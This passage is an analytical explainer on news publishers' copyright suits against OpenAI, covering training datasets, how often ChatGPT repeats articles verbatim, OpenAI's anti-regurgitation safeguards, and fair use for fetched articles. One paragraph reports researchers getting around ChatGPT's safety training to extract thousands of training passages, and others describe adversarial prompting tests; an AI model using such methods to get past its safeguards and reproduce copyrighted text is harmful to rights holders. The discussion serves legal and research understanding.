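|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

Suppose the *Republic*'s 1,000-token article was in the filtered Common Crawl data. That collection held 410 billion tokens, but training used only 180 billion tokens from it, or 60% of the 300 billion training tokens. The article therefore had roughly a 44% chance of being used.

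If the article was in WebText2 instead, the software used it about three times in training. It therefore counted about 6.6 times as much as an article of the same length in Common Crawl (2.9 divided by 0.44). The real ratio could be closer to eight, because WebText2's 22% share of the 300 billion training tokens is 66 billion, which is about 3.5 passes through the collection rather than 2.9. That gap is too large to be rounding.

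The same article would probably not have counted in both places, because OpenAI also tried to remove WebText pages from its Common Crawl data.

The *Daily News* group cites these weights to argue that OpenAI chose data that disproportionately featured the publishers' work, which OpenAI knew to be valuable. OpenAI says that it wanted broad and diverse text and did not target news or any other category. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI gave extra weight to pages that Reddit users liked. Reddit users link to a lot of news, but an upvoted blog post got the same extra weight as a newspaper investigation.

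WebText2's documents averaged about 1,000 tokens. If all 83,266 usatoday.com entries made it into WebText2 at that length, they would have come to about 83 million tokens, or 0.4% of the collection. WebText2 was 22% of the training mix, so these pages would have made up roughly 0.1% of the text used to train GPT-3. That is a lot for a single website, but GPT-3 would almost certainly have worked about as well without it. It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 would have worked as well without any newspapers, because the table does not separate news from everything else.

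The Common Crawl figure may matter more to the publishers' legal claims than the extra weight on WebText2. More than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was never used to train GPT-3. An article's presence in that dataset is therefore good evidence that OpenAI copied it, but only weak evidence that GPT-3 was trained on it.

### What is known about the later models

OpenAI did not publish a comparable table for GPT-3.5, and it stated in its GPT-4 technical report that it was withholding details of "dataset construction". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, defended the secrecy on competitive grounds.

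The Seattle Times and Newsday allege "upon information and belief" that OpenAI put their articles into datasets derived from WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but cannot yet prove. The papers infer this partly from what OpenAI allegedly did to similar publishers.

The New York Daily News and its sister papers infer that OpenAI was still copying their articles because the cutoff date for ChatGPT's built-in knowledge moved from as early as September 2021 to as recently as December 2023. OpenAI had clearly gathered newer text, but the later date doesn't show whose text it was.

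OpenAI acknowledged in a September 2026 brief that it had used a filtered version of Common Crawl and that some of the pages contained news articles. It said it had also built new datasets from a wide variety of other websites, some of which included news articles. The brief covers pretraining generally, but in the authors' case OpenAI says more specifically that it used Common Crawl material for models after GPT-3.5. The models at issue in that case run through GPT-4o mini.

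These concessions are limited. OpenAI admits that its data contains news articles but still calls its use of the publishers' articles "alleged". None of the five news plaintiffs is a USA TODAY Co. paper, and the newest model in the company's complaint, GPT-5.6, came later. Still, it would be surprising if a broad sample of the English-language web contained news from other publishers but none from *USA TODAY*.

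The publishers' September brief is also more precise about WebText2 than the earlier complaints were. PPC Land reports that it places WebText2 in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Common Crawl in GPT-3 and later models. But USA TODAY Co.'s complaint, according to PayAuthors, alleges that its articles entered GPT-3 and later models through both datasets. For GPT-4 and its successors, Common Crawl and the newer datasets now look like better support for that claim than the Reddit collections.

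According to PPC Land's account of the publishers' brief, OpenAI also obtained more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from an academic collection licensed only for noncommercial language education, research and technology development. The *Times* has also alleged that Microsoft supplied OpenAI with scraping software and copyrighted works (Whitford, 2026, *New York Times alleges deeper Microsoft involvement in OpenAI model training*). There is no public report of a similar research collection containing USA TODAY Co.'s papers.

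The best way to settle which articles OpenAI used is to search its training data. In the five news cases, experts compared the publishers' archives with that data. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of them. By that count, about four in ten works were not found, so some articles that USA TODAY Co. published online may not have ended up in a model.

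The experts also had to decide what counts as a match, because extraction and later edits can change an article's text. The *Times* and the *Daily News* group seek summary judgment only for articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. This test should exclude most articles that merely report the same event or quote the same speech.

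The plaintiffs were slow to get access to the data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it lacked tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a tightly controlled "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could inspect the data on laptops that OpenAI provided, and the court ordered one. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI could search the data all along and had begun doing so before the first news publisher sued. The publishers rely on an OpenAI witness's April 2026 testimony, but his most important answers are redacted in the public version of the filing.

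If the publishers are right, OpenAI could search for articles from USA TODAY Co.'s 19 newspapers much faster than it searched for the *Times*'s. The 83,266 figure would then matter far less, because a list of actual articles could replace it.

### The executives' statements

The publishers also quote OpenAI's House of Lords evidence, in which the company called it "impossible" to train today's best models using only works that are out of copyright. OpenAI reasoned that copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. That doesn't show that OpenAI needs newspapers in particular. It also doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have paid, since licensed articles are copyrighted too. The statement was more useful in 2024 as evidence of copying, before OpenAI had acknowledged in court that its data contained news.

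PayAuthors does not quote the Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct, so it is hard to judge how damaging the description is. The executive might well have known how OpenAI gathered its data, because Microsoft built the computers that trained the models. But a harsh description of OpenAI's general practices would not prove that OpenAI copied a particular article from the *Des Moines Register*.

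The publishers may also have trouble using the Microsoft executive's description at trial. Under the federal hearsay rules, a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, such as OpenAI's submission to the Lords. Microsoft is not a defendant, so its executive's statements do not automatically qualify. The publishers would need to find an exception to the rules or question the executive under oath.

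## How often the models repeat articles word for word

ChatGPT may never repeat a newspaper's articles, even if OpenAI trained its models on them. Experts for both sides in the five news cases measured how often it does. They all found that it very rarely repeats articles word for word in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's expert put the rate at about one in a million. The publishers dispute the data behind that figure, and the models repeated more text in tests designed to make them do so. None of this evidence involved USA TODAY Co.'s articles.

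### Why a model stores some passages

A model writes one token at a time, so to repeat a passage word for word it has to get every token right. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, which is very high. Its chance of producing a particular 50-token passage (a little under 40 words) is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60%. General knowledge of how newspapers write rarely makes a model that certain for 50 tokens in a row, so to repeat a passage it usually must have learned that particular passage.

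Models usually repeat a text word for word because it recurs in their training data. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the book authors' case, gives the Gettysburg Address as an example of a text that a model may memorize because thousands of other texts quote it. A model can memorize a much-quoted news excerpt in the same way, and OpenAI concedes that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage.

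*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) showed that larger models also memorize more. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models stored less of each text and relied more on general patterns.

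Distinctive wording also makes word-for-word repetition more likely, because a columnist's unusual phrase may have only one continuation in the training data. A common phrase like "police said the suspect" has thousands, so a model could continue it in many ways.

A model is therefore unlikely to memorize a routine *Des Moines Register* story about a council meeting that appeared on a single web page. It is more likely to memorize a *USA TODAY* investigation that hundreds of other sites quoted. It is also more likely to memorize a story that the company ran on dozens of its own sites, if OpenAI's software failed to recognize the copies.

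### How OpenAI tries to prevent it

To keep its models from repeating text word for word, OpenAI first removes duplicates and near-copies from the training data. For models after GPT-3, it also looked for repeated phrases inside otherwise different documents, such as a passage that many book reviews quote. During training, it avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole collection, and it uses standard techniques that discourage a model from fitting the quirks of individual examples. After pretraining, it trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

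The last safeguard is a filter that checks answers as the model writes them. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training text would be impractical, so OpenAI uses a bloom filter, a compact index that quickly tests whether a sequence of text is probably on a list. The filter sometimes flags a sequence that isn't on the list but never misses one that is. Its weakness is that the list includes only the training sequences that OpenAI's own tests found the models more likely to repeat.

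Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how much text a model stores, while refusals and filters only keep stored text from coming out. A low rate of repetition in ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that the safeguards work, but weaker evidence that the weights contain little newspaper text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT seemed to repeat almost nothing until the researchers found a way around its safety training and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text for about $200. The difference between storing text and repeating it matters for the argument over whether a finished model is itself a copy of the articles.

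The safeguards also show that OpenAI took the problem seriously early. According to the sanctions motion that The New York Times and the other publishers filed in July 2026, the work that led to the filter began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. By June 2023, an internal effort called Project Giraffe had gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations. The public version of the motion redacts OpenAI's test results. In January 2024, OpenAI publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug".

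### What 20 million conversations contained

ChatGPT's stored conversations are the best evidence of what ordinary users receive. OpenAI says the *Times* demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step.

OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, citing its users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the consolidated case, ordered it to do so in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported her finding that OpenAI had not explained how anonymized logs under a protective order would endanger anyone's privacy. She declined to reconsider in December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)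 reported, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of verbatim repetition, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the news cases. That is 0.00012%. The publishers' experts ran their own searches and, by OpenAI's account, found rates that ranged from just under that figure to about one-sixtieth of it:

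| Publisher | Rate of verbatim repetition |
|---|---:|
| *New York Times* and *Daily News* group | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% |

The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports from these searches were 29 and 43 words long. The longer one would be about 6% of a 750-word article.

These percentages come from more than one sample. A single match in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%. The Intercept's rate is lower, so it must come from a larger set, probably the 108 million conversations that OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the brief. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed its filter. Together with the first 20 million, that makes 108 million. Two matches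 in that set would give The Intercept's rate.

The size of each archive also affects how many matches a search is likely to find. The *Times* alone asserts rights in just over 6 million articles, according to PPC Land, so a search for its articles has far more chances of finding a match than a search for a small site's.

At a rate of 24 matches in 20 million conversations, someone who started ten conversations a day would see one match every 200 years or more, on average. Across the whole service, that rate amounts to 1,200 matches per billion conversations.

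*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported that users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million answers, or nearly five each. At that ratio, 18 billion messages would be roughly 3.8 billion conversations. If the rate of repetition had stayed the same, ChatGPT would have repeated a passage from the five plaintiffs' articles about 4,500 times a week, usually no more than a sentence or two.

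### The publishers' objections to the sample

The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. They also say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample. By their account, more than a million had been lost to deletion and another 731,402 to a processing error, which together come to nearly 9%.

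The replacements probably did not change the result much. If the missing 10% had contained matches at ten times the rate of the rest, the total would have risen from 24 to about 46, and the rate to 0.00023%. The wider deletions are harder to assess because they were not random. They included conversations that users deleted or held in ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" mode. People using ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to do either, but nobody has shown that this happened on any scale.

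A better objection is that the redactions could hide copied text. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts, but the publishers say it still hid many names and web addresses. News stories are full of names, and if the tool removed a mayor's name from the middle of a copied paragraph, a search for exact matches would find two short fragments or nothing.

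The sample also leaves out businesses that use OpenAI's models, because it contains only consumer ChatGPT conversations. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed nearly all its records of answers sent through its API, which lets developers build the models into their own products. They also object that the sample underrepresents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, which raise a separate question about copying.

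OpenAI has responded that the 20 million conversations are representative of all the logs, and that the older collections the publishers wanted were incomplete and unrepresentative. It has also defended deletion on user privacy grounds.

The publishers ask Stein to go further and find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. That finding would be hard to reconcile with their own experts' results. The opening expert reports from both sides identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, or about 0.00006%. Most of those conversations dated from before the filter, so if the filter were the main limit on regurgitation, the rate should have been higher in them, not lower. One possible explanation is that many of the older conversations came from ChatGPT's first months, when most people were using GPT-3.5, and a more capable model might have repeated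 more. Even so, the publishers' case on this point currently rests more on OpenAI's failure to keep logs than on any regurgitation found so far.

### How the definition changes the rate

A search for verbatim text can miss an article that a model has copied with a few words changed. A looser search finds more of this copying, but it also finds more coincidental matches, because thousands of reporters have used stock phrases such as "could not immediately be reached for comment".

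In a letter to the court before it produced the sample, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of outputs had relevant content. That is roughly 8 to 50 times the verbatim rate that OpenAI's expert later found, but the two figures come from different data, and relevant content isn't necessarily copied text.

The figure is much higher under a still looser definition. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni et al., 2024) gave popular chatbots everyday writing tasks and found that up to 15% of their text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is only about eight words, and much of that overlap would be stock phrases that no newspaper could own.

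The rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI divides by conversations, and dividing by the 95 million answers instead would lower its rate to about 0.000025%. The publishers could reasonably object that most conversations have nothing to do with news. If 1% were about news, and all 24 matches came from those, the rate among them would be 0.012%, or about one in 8,300. OpenAI's figure is a fair estimate of how often people in general receive copied passages, but not of how often people looking for news do.

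### Tests that tried to make the models repeat articles

Experts also tested directly how much the models can repeat, which may be far more than users normally see.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 710 randomly chosen articles | More than 68,000 answers | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, using adversarial prompts | 19 articles, one from each of the plaintiffs' outlets | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
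| Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis | Those publishers' works | More than 250 million prompts | Part of the text from under 2.6% of works |
| The book authors' expert | The authors' books | More than 5.3 million prompts | Longest passage: 1,899 words |

OpenAI's test of 710 articles is good evidence that asking about an article does not normally produce its text, but it cannot rule out that the models memorized a small minority of articles. Even if a random sample of 710 contains no such articles, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be as many as 46,000 of the 10.8 million works in the news cases.

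The adversarial test was too small to support a strong conclusion. An average of 2.3% across 19 articles could mean that the models repeated a sentence from each, or 44% of one article and nothing from the others. The expert also used only one article from each outlet, so the *Times* supplied one of the 19 even though it asserts more than half of the works.

The publishers' experts worked on a much larger scale and used nonpublic models and special settings that ChatGPT users don't have. OpenAI argues that the results are therefore irrelevant to what users see. Where the experts recovered text, they got less than 4.4% of the article on average, or about 33 words of a 750-word story. If the 2.6% ceiling applied evenly to the *Times*'s works, though, it would allow for partial copies of about 157,000 articles.

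A model can also repeat long passages even if it repeats little on average. The book authors' expert got a 1,899-word excerpt of *A Game of Thrones* from one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI notes that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but it is as long as about two and a half 750-word newspaper articles.

The publishers' best-known evidence is older than all of these tests. With its original complaint, The New York Times (2023) filed 100 examples in which GPT-4's output contained long stretches identical to *Times* articles. The examples show that GPT-4 had memorized at least parts of some articles, but not how common this was, since that would require a count of failed attempts. OpenAI says the *Times* manipulated its prompts to force the result. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang for the underlying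 prompts and outputs and for permission to question the consultant who worked on the examples.

### What independent researchers have found

Academic researchers have recovered far more text from some models, mostly from famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the researchers could measure what it had memorized without a company's filter blocking the output. But even the largest models they studied had not memorized most of the books.

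Commercial models can also memorize whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. This result supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards work, but it doesn't show how much of the book GPT-4.1's weights contain, because the model stopped.

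The research closest to the newspaper cases also favors OpenAI. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) tested models on *Times* articles and found that OpenAI's were less likely to repeat them than models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. It also found that models with more than 100 billion weights memorized markedly more.

Language models' memorization of Harry Potter is a poor guide to how much they memorize newspapers in general, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet. It is still evidence against any general claim that the models cannot store long texts.

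### USA TODAY Co.'s articles

No expert in the five news cases tested an article from USA TODAY Co.'s newspapers. The 19 outlets in OpenAI's adversarial test are not the 19 newspapers over which USA TODAY Co. is suing. The experts also tested older models than GPT-5.6. According to PayAuthors, the GPT-5.6 answers in the company's complaint repeat articles that the model had just fetched from the web.

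OpenAI's expert searched for works from a pool of 10.8 million and found 24 matches. If matches rise in proportion to the number of works, a rough guess is that a search for 500,000 USA TODAY Co. articles would find about one match in 20 million conversations. The real number could be higher, because the company's papers share stories and many other sites quote *USA TODAY*, or lower, if OpenAI's newer safeguards are better.

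USA TODAY Co. can prove that OpenAI copied its articles for training without showing that a model repeats them, but it would need its own tests to show that GPT-5.6 has memorized them. Rothwell Figg knows what to ask for because its client in the earlier litigation, the *Daily News* group, has already paid for such tests. Repeating them would depend on whether OpenAI has to provide the same access to nonpublic models and settings.

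## Articles fetched and summarized in ChatGPT's answers

ChatGPT can repeat an article that its model never memorized, because it can fetch the article while answering a question. USA TODAY Co. says it has recent examples of this. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses the pages it fetches to answer in its own words, so much of this dispute depends on when a summary infringes copyright.

### From a question to an answer

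When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot had no information about events after its training data ended. OpenAI added Browse in early 2023 to fix this. In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI explains the process using the example of a user who asks when MoMA, the New York art museum, opens today. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context, such as the city and the date.

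The query goes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links and short snippets, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT then selects pages that might be relevant and requests their content. Browse picks out an excerpt from each page, and the model uses the excerpts to write an answer with links to the sources. Users never see the excerpts. OpenAI also says that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

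An article can be copied at each of these steps:

| Step | What happens to the text | How much of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, copies the page for Bing's index | Probably all of it |
| Search | Bing sends OpenAI a snippet | A few lines |
| Fetching | The newspaper's server sends OpenAI the page | Usually all of it |
| Reading | Browse gives the model an excerpt | Part of it |
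| Answering | ChatGPT writes a reply, which OpenAI may store | Anything from a single fact to long passages |

Microsoft makes the first copy. Newspapers have long tolerated this kind of copying because search engines send them readers. USA TODAY Co. did not sue Microsoft, so its case over retrieval starts with the text that OpenAI receives. A fetched page is very likely a copy in the legal sense if OpenAI keeps it for more than a moment. OpenAI also added its own crawler for Browse, OAI-SearchBot, in 2024. If OpenAI uses it to keep an index of news pages, it may hold whole articles for much longer than it takes to answer a question.

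OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the instances where the five news plaintiffs accuse Browse of copying, it only received a Bing snippet and never requested the page. This is a good point about most of the alleged copies, since a snippet may contain little that copyright protects. But the 96% is a share of instances, not of the text copied. If a snippet has 30 words and an article has 750, then in 1,000 instances, 960 snippets would total 28,800 words and 40 full articles would total 30,000. The remaining 4% could therefore account for about half of the copied text.

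The examples in OpenAI's brief also favor OpenAI. Besides the question about the museum's hours, the brief includes a real conversation from September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. No newspaper owns the answer to either question. If a user asked ChatGPT to explain a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, ChatGPT would have to use far more of a single article.

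### The GPT-5.6 answers in Exhibit B

According to PayAuthors, the publishers say that the GPT-5.6 answers in Exhibit B to their complaint reproduce articles from the *Indianapolis Star*, the *Detroit Free Press*, the *Tennessean* and other papers. If the answers contain long passages, the 96% figure is not a defense, because a snippet is too short to supply them.

PayAuthors does not report how much of each article the answers repeat or what prompts produced them. If someone asked what happened at a council meeting and ChatGPT replied with eight paragraphs of the *Tennessean*'s story, the answer would replace the article. If the publishers' lawyers pasted in a link and asked for the full text, the result would still be a copy, but OpenAI could argue that few readers use ChatGPT this way.

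Perplexity, the AI search company that has licensed USA TODAY Co.'s journalism, has taken this argument further in its defense against the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports Perplexity's position that users' queries, not "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", produce any infringing answers. *Cartoon Network* gives the argument some support, because the appeals court held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings they ordered on its remote video recorder. But those customers chose the specific program, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT an open question chooses only the topic, and OpenAI's software chooses the article.

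The publishers probably don't need evidence from real users yet. In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI objected that only the plaintiff's lawyers or experts had obtained copies of Ziff Davis articles from ChatGPT. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) held that these copies made it plausible that other people had received similar answers. The ruling concerned a claim about copyright management information, but the same reasoning should help the claims based on Exhibit B survive a motion to dismiss. The exhibit would not show how often ordinary readers get such answers, which the publishers would need to investigate later.

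In one of the older cases, the *Daily News* group alleges in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot returned the entire text of a *Chicago Tribune* article on March 22, 2024, one day after the paper put it online. Copilot also allegedly reproduced nearly all of a *Daily News* story about the Yankees and a solar eclipse. Retrieval is the only realistic explanation for the *Tribune* example, because developers don't retrain large models overnight. If the allegation is right, a chatbot with web access can return a whole article, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT does so, since the two products have different safeguards.

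USA TODAY Co. also alleges that OpenAI trained its models to summarize articles instead of linking to them. OpenAI's brief describes answers that come "complete with links to their sources". Both could be true, because an answer can include a link and still leave the reader with no reason to click it. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers in the older cases quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question".

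To prove the allegation about training, USA TODAY Co. would need OpenAI's records of which answers it rewarded when it refined its models. But training a model to summarize isn't infringement if the summaries contain only facts. The records would be more useful as evidence that OpenAI meant its answers to replace articles.

### When a summary infringes

A copyright owner has to show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. The usual test is whether an ordinary person would overlook the differences and conclude that one work came from the other. For works that mix protected and unprotected material, as news articles do, courts apply a "more discerning" version of the test and disregard similarities in facts and ideas.

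Stein applied this test to ChatGPT's news summaries in an April 2025 opinion (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The Center for Investigative Reporting had complained about detailed summaries of its articles, usually in bullet points, which it called abridgments. Stein found that the summaries differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He held that they were not substantially similar as a matter of law and dismissed that part of the claim for good.

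Stein reached a different result for fiction in October 2025. In *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Dike, Ding and Webb describe a ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* that covered its setting, main characters and plot. Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim because a reasonable observer could find the summary substantially similar to the novel. He said his earlier ruling was different because the news summaries had repeated only facts, while Martin had invented the material in his novel. He did not find that the summary infringed, and he left the question of fair use for later.

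An invented example shows where the line falls. Suppose the *Tennessean* published this paragraph:

> On Tuesday the county closed the Harlan Street bridge, which for eleven years had carried 9,000 cars a day on bolts that inspectors had already condemned. Dana Ruiz, an engineer, had warned commissioners in 2019 and 2022 that the north span was "living on borrowed time," and they responded by thanking her and repaving the road.

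ChatGPT might fetch the article and reply with a list:

- The county closed the Harlan Street bridge on Tuesday.
- About 9,000 cars crossed it each day.
- Inspectors condemned its bolts 11 years ago.
- Dana Ruiz, an engineer, told commissioners in 2019 and 2022 that the north span was unsafe.
- The county repaved the road after her warnings.

Under the April ruling, this list almost certainly doesn't infringe. It contains nearly everything a reader would want to know, but all of it is fact, and it leaves out the paragraph's structure and dry last sentence.

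ChatGPT might instead reply with a paraphrase:

> The county closed the Harlan Street bridge on Tuesday. For 11 years, 9,000 vehicles a day had crossed it on bolts that inspectors had long since condemned. After engineer Dana Ruiz warned commissioners in 2019 and again in 2022 that the north span was "living on borrowed time," they thanked her and repaved the road.

This version is much riskier because it paraphrases the original's four sentences in the same order and keeps the ironic ending. It shares at most 14 consecutive words with the original, so a search for verbatim text could easily miss it. Still, a court would first set aside the facts and Ruiz's remark, since the newspaper doesn't own her words, leaving only the opening, the order and the joke at the end. If ChatGPT paraphrased one paragraph of a long article this way, a judge might find that it had taken too little to matter,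 but if it paraphrased the whole article this way, a jury could well find infringement.

If a novelist had invented the bridge, the engineer and the careless commissioners, the bulleted list would be a plot summary. A list like this that covered the whole book could infringe under the October ruling, even though the same list is safe when the events are real.

OpenAI reads the April ruling broadly, arguing in its brief that Stein has "already rejected" the claim that its models infringe articles by summarizing their facts. Stein did reject that claim, but he examined only the summaries in one exhibit from one publisher. He did not hold that every ChatGPT news summary is lawful, and he could not have considered the answers in Exhibit B.

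He relied partly on *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), which OpenAI also cites. The appeals court in that case said that a rival may report the same facts in a different arrangement and phrasing. But the defendant, which sold English abstracts of Japanese business news, lost on most of them because they were close to direct translations. The court also rejected its fair use defense.

Local newspapers may be more likely than national ones to find close paraphrases of their articles. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can read fifty sources on a hurricane and combine them. Such an answer is unlikely to follow any one article closely. But if the *Des Moines Register* is the only outlet that covered a zoning dispute, ChatGPT has only one account to summarize. Limiting how many words it takes from each source would not prevent it from following that account's structure.

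Publishers have also tried to protect the facts in recent news, not only the wording of their articles. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court let the AP stop a rival from taking its news while it was still fresh, under the "hot news" doctrine of unfair competition. Later decisions greatly narrowed the doctrine. The *Times* and the *Daily News* group tried to use it against OpenAI, but Stein held in April 2025 that they had not plausibly alleged a hot news claim. USA TODAY Co. did not bring one, so it has to rely on the expression in its articles.

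### Fair use and the copies behind an answer

OpenAI may need a defense even when ChatGPT's answers contain only facts. If its software fetched and stored an article, OpenAI copied protected expression before ChatGPT generated an answer. OpenAI argues that these internal copies are fair use because their purpose is to extract facts, which nobody owns.

The fair use argument relies on cases such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied the code of Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. A California-based appeals court held that this was fair use, even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's, because Accolade had to copy the code to reach the parts that copyright didn't protect. OpenAI can argue by analogy that software must load an article's text to find facts in it, such as opening hours or a vote count, and that a newspaper has no right to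 stop competition based on facts.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, is more important because its holding binds Stein. Google had scanned millions of whole books so that people could search them and see short snippets. The appeals court held that this was fair use. It recognized that an author might lose a sale when a snippet supplies a historical fact, but said copyright generally doesn't protect against that loss. OpenAI also stresses the court's view that the relevant amount of text is what the public can see, rather than what Google copied internally.

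But Google took more care to avoid replacing books than OpenAI's summary of the case suggests. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and collections of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader needed. Many news stories are similar, since a reader who learns the score or the verdict from a chatbot may not need the article. OpenAI would reply that the reader needed only a fact, and the Google Books court would probably agree. That reply is much less convincing when ChatGPT also supplies the background, quotations and explanation.

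According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue in their October brief that retrieval isn't transformative because it serves the same purpose as the original articles, delivering the news to readers. They add that the defendants copied whole articles and that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove there was no market harm. The purpose argument is stronger for retrieval than for training, because someone who asks ChatGPT what the city council decided last night wants what a newspaper's website offers.

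The appeals court ruled for a news company on fairly similar facts in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts, made them searchable and let its business clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search function was somewhat transformative but held that the service was not fair use because it gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programs. OpenAI's brief in the news cases does not list the decision among its authorities. OpenAI could argue that its case is different because TVEyes delivered the original footage, while ChatGPT usually writes new sentences. That argument would not help with an answer that reproduced most of an article.

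One of OpenAI's arguments for pretraining also weakens its position on Browse. OpenAI says that most of the *Times* works at issue were published decades ago and that learning facts from them does not affect demand for today's news. But Browse can fetch today's news, although whether it reduces newspapers' readership is a separate factual dispute.

The US government's support for OpenAI may not cover summaries of fetched articles either. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says the government wants courts to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public outputs.

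A single ruling on Browse may therefore not settle much, because even if Stein held that fetching a page to extract a fact is fair use, a jury could still find that particular answers copied too much. OpenAI appears to accept something like this in a footnote to its argument on pretraining, where it says that a claim about any particular output would need a separate infringement analysis. USA TODAY Co. therefore has reason to keep its claims about the Exhibit B answers separate from any general challenge to web search.

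### The Wikimedia Foundation's position

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has asked Stein to treat training and retrieval differently. Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026) reports that the foundation's proposed brief, dated October 29, 2026, supported neither side. The brief argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

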